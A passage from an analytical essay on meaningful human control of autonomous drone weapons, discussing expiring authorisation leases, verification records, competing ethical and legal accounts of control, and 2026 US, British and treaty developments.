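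The remedy is to replace the veto message with consent that expires unless it is renewed. Computer engineers use a similar device, called a lease, when one machine lets another use something for a limited time. For example, headquarters could send the drones a signed renewal every minute, each valid for ten minutes. A drone whose latest renewal had expired would lock its warhead. Headquarters could therefore stop the attack by no longer sending renewals, and no message would have to reach the drones. A transmitter could send the renewals automatically unless one of the five signatories objected, so they would not have to sign 120 times in two hours.

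With jamming from 14:40, the last renewal would run out by 14:50, five minutes before the surrender. If each renewal lasted 30 minutes, the drones could go on attacking until 15:10, 15 minutes after the surrender. In general, a revocation takes effect no later than one full lease after headquarters stops renewing. The enemy can also ground the drones by jamming them for that long. A longer lease lets the drones operate through longer jamming but can delay a revocation for longer, and no length avoids this trade-off. A commander might accept a 30-minute lease over empty farmland but only a two-minute lease near the road.

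Jamming may also block the revocation from reaching only some of the drones. If three of the eight miss it, those three may still attack. The others could relay it by short-range radio, which would help wherever the jamming is weakest.

### Jamming and the Ukrainian cases

The war in Ukraine shows why armed forces are tempted to abandon the abort design. If the enemy can jam most of an area, a drone that aborts when it loses its link is of little use there, but one that recognises its own target can still hit it. Better jamming therefore makes autonomy more useful, even to a force that would rather keep people in charge. Both sides also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Radio jammers can't cut this connection, but the fibre limits range and can snag.

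A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024, which became public in 2026, may have been the first time fully autonomous drones killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten drones came down on a field and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of the selected area. A manufacturer has reasons to make a weapon sound effective, and the article offers no independent evidence of what the software did. If his description is right, people chose the area and left the choice of targets within it to the drones.

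Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* relays further details from the New York Times investigation into the Russian strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, in July 2026. Ukrainian investigators and other experts examined the wreckage and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial chip suited to image recognition, but no components for remote piloting.

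Accounts differ on what the operators had decided. In Help Net Security's and Outlook India's versions, they sent the drone to the area and software chose the object to hit. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's version, they programmed it to destroy propane tanks at the station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. On that account, the operators had approved a category of target, much as the signatories of the invented order would. The difference matters for blame but is hard to determine from wreckage. Missing radio parts show that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but investigators would need a mission file that survived in its memory to learn what its operators had programmed it to look for. Neither article gives a Russian account.

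If the drone did hit the building by accident, bad flying caused the deaths as much as the machine's choice of target did. A quorum would not have prevented the bad flying, and the drone had no receiver, so no revocation could have reached it. People had also sent a warhead to a petrol station in a city, which is a serious charge against them whatever the software did next.

### Records that inspectors could check

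Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that when a drone flies jammed behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. He thinks a court is unlikely to convict a commander whose weapon killed unforeseeably while nobody could observe it.

On behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to keep evidence so that each use of force could be verified afterwards. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, since an engineer could add one with an update.

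The operator's console would save the video and data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Each would carry their code on a physical key. The state would keep this record. A sealed device on the console, the "glass box", would compute a hash of the record and store it with the time of the command to fire. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. The device is called a glass box because outsiders would know exactly how its hardware and software work.

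A second glass box on the weapon would log the moment of firing and receive the console's hash over the radio link. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit regularly, check that the boxes worked and copy their contents. If somebody later suspected that a weapon had fired by itself, the inspectors could ask the state for the record of that attack and check three things:

- The record still produces the stored hash, so nobody has changed it since the attack.
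- The command at the console came before the shot.
- The weapon's box holds the console's hash, so the two were in contact at the time.

Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. A hash cannot show that the record was true when the console made it, and inspectors would learn nothing from a weapon that the state had never registered.

The scheme fits remotely controlled weapons better than the 20 drones. It assumes a working link at the moment of firing, so an attack under jamming would lack the console's hash and look like a forbidden autonomous attack. The drones would also destroy their own boxes, because they explode when they attack. A force could adapt the scheme by depositing a hash of the signed order with the inspectors before launch and having each drone transmit its last images before impact. If jamming blocked the images, the inspectors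 would have only the deposited hash, which would prove what people had approved but not what the drone hit.

Secrecy also limits the inspectors. The images in a record can reveal how good a sensor is, where a unit was and how it fights, so states would refuse to hand them over routinely. The inspectors would therefore hold only hashes, which Gubrud and Altmann describe as useless to a spy. The time stamps are more sensitive, because a list of them would show when and how often a force had fired.

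Gubrud and Altmann expect a state under suspicion to reveal selected details to an inquiry. A single hash makes this difficult because inspectors need the whole record to recompute it. The glass box could instead hash the order, the signatures and the video separately, so that a state could reveal the order and signatures but withhold the video. Inspectors could then confirm who had approved the attack and within what limits, but not whether the vehicle in the video was a tank.

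## Meaningful human control in argument and in law

A complete record could prove who approved the attack by the 20 drones, but not that those people controlled it. Since 2013 diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued over what such control requires, usually under the name "meaningful human control". The main accounts describe a single operator or commander and do not discuss a quorum.

Two versions of the invented attack help test them. Under a *broad order*, three of the five signatories tell the drones to stop the enemy brigade before dark, and the drones choose what to attack. Under a *single approval*, one trained supervisor studies a drone's pictures of one tank in a field, knows why the tank matters, checks for civilians and permits only that attack. The authorisation order for armoured vehicles in the square falls between the two.

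### From Article 36 to Roff and Moyes

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to Wood (2026). He was urging the British government to regulate autonomous weapons and asked for such control "over individual attacks". Article 36 listed three requirements. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human operator must start the attack with a deliberate act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

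The term "meaningful human control" caught on partly because it was vague. Most governments could agree that people should keep control of weapons, even though they had not settled what that meant and disagreed about which weapons counted as autonomous.

In their 2016 briefing, Roff and Moyes tried to give the term more content. They started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. But a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control either. Roff and Moyes concluded that human control needs four things:

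- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users;
- accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings;
- human action at the right time, with a chance to intervene before it is too late;
- people who are accountable to a definite standard.

The premise about the "fire" button also applies to a quorum, since three signatories who approve a prompt without understanding it have no more control than one. Several people can still help to meet the four requirements, because one may know the weapon, another the ground and another the law. Roff and Moyes write of "a person or persons", and note that different people act at different points, for example by maintaining the weapon or gathering information about the area. They consider the most important act to be the one that connects this information to the use of force.

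The broad order would fail Roff and Moyes's test whoever signed it, because nobody would judge each attack. The single approval would pass if the drone behaved predictably and something could still stop it in time. Roff and Moyes accept that another system may stop it instead of a person, so a permission that expires when the radio link fails could meet this condition.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more abstract account in 2018. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do if their actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allowed the process to include machines, so that a person could control a machine without steering it. They set two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

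Tracking concerns how the machine behaves. Wood quotes the requirement that a system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons" that matter in the circumstances. Suppose again that the enemy begins moving its wounded in troop carriers. The signatories now have a strong reason to spare those carriers. A drone that attacks them anyway follows its order but fails to track that reason.

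Tracing requires that investigators be able to link a weapon's actions to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of its use. A commander who sent out drones without knowing that they confuse tractors with troop carriers would not qualify.

A quorum helps mainly with the tracing condition. One person with enough understanding satisfies it, and a group of five is more likely to include such a person. It is less clear whether the condition is met when the operator understands only the software, the legal adviser only the law and the commander only the plan. Together they know enough, but perhaps none of them grasps what the drones are likely to do to people in the square.

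Extra signatures do not improve tracking, because they do not change how a drone responds after launch. They can also make it harder to know whose reasons the drone should track. The commander may have signed to protect a river crossing, and the ministry official to reassure an ally. If the enemy brigade turns away from the river, the commander's reason no longer applies, but the official's still does. The signatories have agreed only on the text of the order, so that text would need to state the purpose of the attack and what would end the permission to attack.

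Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected autonomous weapons to fail the tracking condition, because they thought such weapons could not follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the many morally relevant features of a battlefield. The broad order would clearly fail for these reasons. The single approval does much better, because the supervisor can respond to reasons until the moment of approval and the drone acts alone only for the last few seconds.

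### Five levels of control

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, reject the idea of one standard for every weapon. In their model people must always do three jobs. They must catch the weapon's errors before civilians suffer, remain answerable in court if the attack is a war crime, and make the decisions about life and death themselves. How closely people must be involved depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini measure this involvement on five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

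| Level | Who does what | In the invented attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person finds the target and starts the attack | The supervisor spots a tank on the video and sends a drone to hit it |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | The software marks six vehicles and the supervisor picks one |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | A drone asks for permission to hit one particular tank |
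| 4 | Software selects and attacks unless a person stops it | A drone announces its attack and the supervisor has a few seconds to cancel |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks, with nobody involved after activation | The drones search the square by themselves |

They would require Level 1 or 2 by default. States could agree on exceptions, each setting a minimum level for a kind of weapon in a kind of place. A system that only shoots down missiles might operate at Level 4. Level 3 might be enough for a target that people had chosen during planning, or in a place with no civilians, such as the open sea. Weapons that loiter, learn or act as a swarm would normally need Level 1 or 2 because their behaviour is harder to predict. Twenty drones searching a square that contains a town and a busy road would belong to this group.

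Signatures collected before launch do not change the level. The broad order leaves the drones at Level 5 however many people sign it. So does the authorisation order, unless its area and hours are so narrow that the signatories have in effect chosen the targets. The single approval is at Level 2 if the supervisor chose among several vehicles and at Level 3 if the software offered only one. A person offered only one target can agree without making the comparison that a choice requires, so a force that wanted several people to approve each attack would do well to show them the vehicles that the software had ranked lower.

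The Netherlands has taken a much more permissive "wider loop" view, in which commanders can exercise meaningful control while they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this might work for a fixed target that planners have already found, such as the missile depot in the earlier example. It works badly for drones that search for targets, because planners cannot assess a vehicle that nobody has seen.

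British experience with the Brimstone missile supports their caution. An early version searched by itself for vehicles inside a box that an operator had drawn on the map. The Royal Air Force could not use that mode under its rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 it issued an urgent request for a laser-guided version so that a person could pick the target, although no treaty on autonomous weapons required the change.

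The model's weak point is that it depends on international agreement. Read strictly, its default would forbid the automatic modes of ship defences such as Aegis until states agreed on an exception for them.

### Whether the standard is redundant or too strict

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, finds little in the standard of meaningful human control that is both new and useful. Reviewing Article 36's three requirements, she says the law of armed conflict already obliges commanders to gather information before an attack. She considers accountability important, but says it comes afterwards and has no effect on how the weapon performs. In her view, a deliberate human act for each attack would count as control but would sacrifice the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Trabucco argues that the law requires weapons to comply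 with its rules and does not explicitly require human control.

She is right about information. Her point about accountability is weaker because, as Roff and Moyes argue, people who expect an investigation may behave differently before the attack, though experiments on accountability have had mixed results.

Trabucco looks for human control at every stage of a weapon's life. Designers limit what it can do, planners decide whether to use it in a city or at sea, and operators supervise it. She imagines a future Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle 15 seconds from a residential area and requests authorisation to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks people would ask only whether the operator had control, when they should also ask about the drone's designers and the planner who had allowed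 it to strike in remote areas.

Her example also shows why a quorum does not fix a bad default. The drone would fire unless the operator objected, so the operator had only a veto. Three operators would have needed longer to answer than one, and the drone would have fired anyway. Even with only one operator, a drone that held its fire until somebody approved would have spared the six people.

Wood objects that the standard is too strict. He argues that if meaningful control requires a person to take part in each attack, it is in effect a ban on autonomous weapons, presented as a condition for using them. It would also forbid missile defences that few people oppose.

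In his view people can exercise control before launch by choosing the weapon's sensors, range and warhead, and the place and time of the attack. He gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it over farmland at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. If the commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and understands what the weapon will do there, the weapon is a means of carrying out the commander's will.

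Wood contrasts such "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones, to which people hand over their own judgement. His main example is software that recommends targets. A person may approve every strike and still control very little, because they defer to the software's recommendations. Contrary to the usual ranking, then, a supervisor who accepts 20 recommended tanks in a row may have less control than signatories who wrote a careful order for drones they could not call back. Evidence on automation bias partly supports this. But software can also draft the order, and the signatories may then defer to it too.

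Wood answers the tracking condition with the example of a smart thermostat that keeps an office comfortable for its owner. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but Wood thinks the owner controls it and should have remembered the visit. Likewise, a person who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it criminally.

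This use of the word is coherent, but it makes control an easy standard to meet. If reckless shooting counts as controlled, showing that people controlled an attack does little to establish whether they should have permitted it. Wood accepts this. He does not present his argument as a case for autonomous weapons, and he thinks other legal and ethical rules may forbid many of them.

The authorisation order meets Wood's standard if the people behind it understand the drones and can reasonably foresee what they will do. It is doubtful that the broad order does, since the signatories could hardly foresee whether the drones would attack tanks, lorries or a bridge. The single approval meets the standard unless the supervisor merely defers to the software. One competent commander is enough in each case, so a quorum adds nothing to control in Wood's sense.

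However, Wood assumes that everyone acts in good faith, reasoning that rules mean nothing to people who do not. A multi-signature lock is meant partly for people who act in bad faith, such as a rogue commander who can ignore a rule but cannot easily arm a warhead without the other signatures. The scheme could therefore be worth having as protection against misuse, even if one honest officer would already have all the control that Wood requires.

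### The dignity objection

Some critics think that even a lawful and accurate attack wrongs the people it kills if no human decided to kill them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, developing an idea of Thomas Nagel's, argues that soldiers must acknowledge the humanity of their enemies even while fighting them. He finds it profoundly disrespectful to let a machine select the target, because then nobody has decided whether that person should live or die.

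The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a robot is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Her comparison defends the robot, but the complaint is mainly about the people who send it. It is harder to answer the reply that artillery crews and minelayers do not know whom they will kill either. Critics must then condemn those weapons too, or explain why software makes a difference. They might answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, kills a particular person for matching a description.

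The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warned in August that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on the organisation's law blog, repeated the call for a ban, arguing that machines should not decide who lives or dies.

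Such a ban would not cover the 20 drones, because they attack vehicles. Yet a tank usually has three or four people inside, and their dignity matters as much as that of soldiers on foot. The better reasons for treating vehicles differently are practical. Software can recognise a tank more reliably than it can recognise a fighter, and soldiers can abandon a vehicle that has become a target.

Several signatures on an order to attack "enemy fighters in the square" would not answer the objection, because no signatory would know whom the drones would kill. The quorum might make matters worse if each signatory regarded the deaths as somebody else's decision. The single approval comes closer to what Sparrow wants, if the supervisor thinks about the people in the picture and does not just confirm that they belong to a category.

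### American policy after the June order

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of control. In 2018 the United States told other governments that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation and need not involve manual control. It emphasised human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Wood notes that the Pentagon's directive also requires autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators", with clear feedback on their status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

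The single approval would satisfy this policy, and the authorisation order could too if the drones had passed the senior review. The broad order would be harder to defend, because under the directive a weapon should stay within a time and place that match the commander's intentions. The directive does not call for more than one person to approve an attack, since the senior review covers only types of weapon.

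The targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes present systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV republished. Humans would then have a veto over actions instead of having to consent to them, the arrangement that failed in Trabucco's example. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and states that using it requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not include those guidelines. The Pentagon has not published the text, and Bloomberg's account mentions no requirement for several approvers.

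President Trump's order of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on the order by 8 June, so the deadline fell in early September at the latest. The order required the Pentagon to preserve the chain of command and operational authority, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published the week the 90 days ran out. The article argued that better definitions would not be enough and called for "hardcoding human control", whereas Tan had argued in July for updating the definitions.

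A multi-signature lock is one way to hardcode control. It would best fit an order to preserve the chain of command if it always required the commander's signature.

No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have made changes without announcing them, as it did when it revised its targeting doctrine in April, but it would have to tell Congress about a new directive.

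The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up a command that would use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets out the timetable. The command would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and begin operating by 1 October 2027. The mission statement quoted in the article covers building and sustaining unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, but not who may authorise an attack.

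### Britain's reported rethink

Since 2022 the British government has said that it opposes weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement. In June 2026 Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* relayed a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates.

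The official's remark explains the pressure on British forces to act quickly. It is a poor argument about accuracy, because an enemy's indifference to civilians does not help a British drone tell a tank from a tractor. The report also described what officials were considering, not a decision.

Britain could drop the reported requirement and still keep its published formula, "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase might mean that a person chooses each target in a town but only signs an authorisation order at sea. Neither the requirement nor the formula calls for a second approver.

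### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations on a binding treaty to guarantee meaningful human control, but several military powers, including the United States, resisted. A year later states agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but they did not agree on what this required.

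In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), so the result could become a treaty or a political declaration. The group came to use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks some states probably found the older term too political. The group's 2025 draft, which he quotes, also said that the people responsible for a weapon should be able to predict, trace and explain its effects, and should operate it under "a responsible chain of command".

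The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, outlined the agreed elements to diplomats the following week, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe the weapons concerned and confirm that international humanitarian law applies to them. They require human judgement and control to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and specify how people must exercise both. They also cover reducing risks during a weapon's life, understanding its likely effects and holding people accountable. The chair did not mention a minimum number of approvers.

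At the same session Austria said the outcome fell well below its expectations. It said a few delegations, which it did not name, had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria still wanted states to use the text as the basis for negotiating a new protocol, and warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. Those 66 were only just over half of the 128 states that Le Poidevin (2026) reported were in the talks.

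Russia opposed new restrictions. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the September session that he saw no convincing argument for them and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, and Britain asked for one with broad support. Neither called for a binding treaty in its statement.

The convention's review conference in November ended with a compromise, A News reported. States did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, but they gave the experts two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A News does not name the states that prevented treaty negotiations, though Russia had made its position clear in September. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity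 and recalled that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations.

Those 163 states cannot outvote the others under the convention, but they could negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this in the 1990s, when talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines. The resulting treaty has more than 160 parties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. If governments negotiated a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way, it might not bind the states most likely to use them.

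### What a second approver would change in law

International humanitarian law does not require several people to approve an attack either. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, on which Roff and Moyes rely, imposes duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The plural "those" covers any number of people, including one.

A quorum could bring more people under the legal duty to take feasible precautions. If an attack cannot go ahead without three signatures, each signatory arguably helps to decide on it and so has that duty. A signatory who had not read the file could not safely rely on the other two. Legal advisers, who today only advise, might become decision-makers if they had to sign. This could make signatories more careful, or make it harder to find anyone willing to sign.

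Signatures would help prosecutors only in some cases. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that nobody may have either when an autonomous weapon does something unexpected. A signed order and its file would show what each person had seen and approved. If the order permitted an attack on an ambulance, the three signatories would have little defence, but if a drone mistook the ambulance for a troop carrier, they could all say that they had not approved an attack on an ambulance.

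A government could also present five signatures on a broad order as proof of human control. Roff and Moyes, and Amoroso and Tamburrini, would reject that claim because the signatories would not have judged any particular attack. Negotiators who wanted a quorum as an extra safeguard would therefore have to limit what one order may cover as well as set how many people must sign it.
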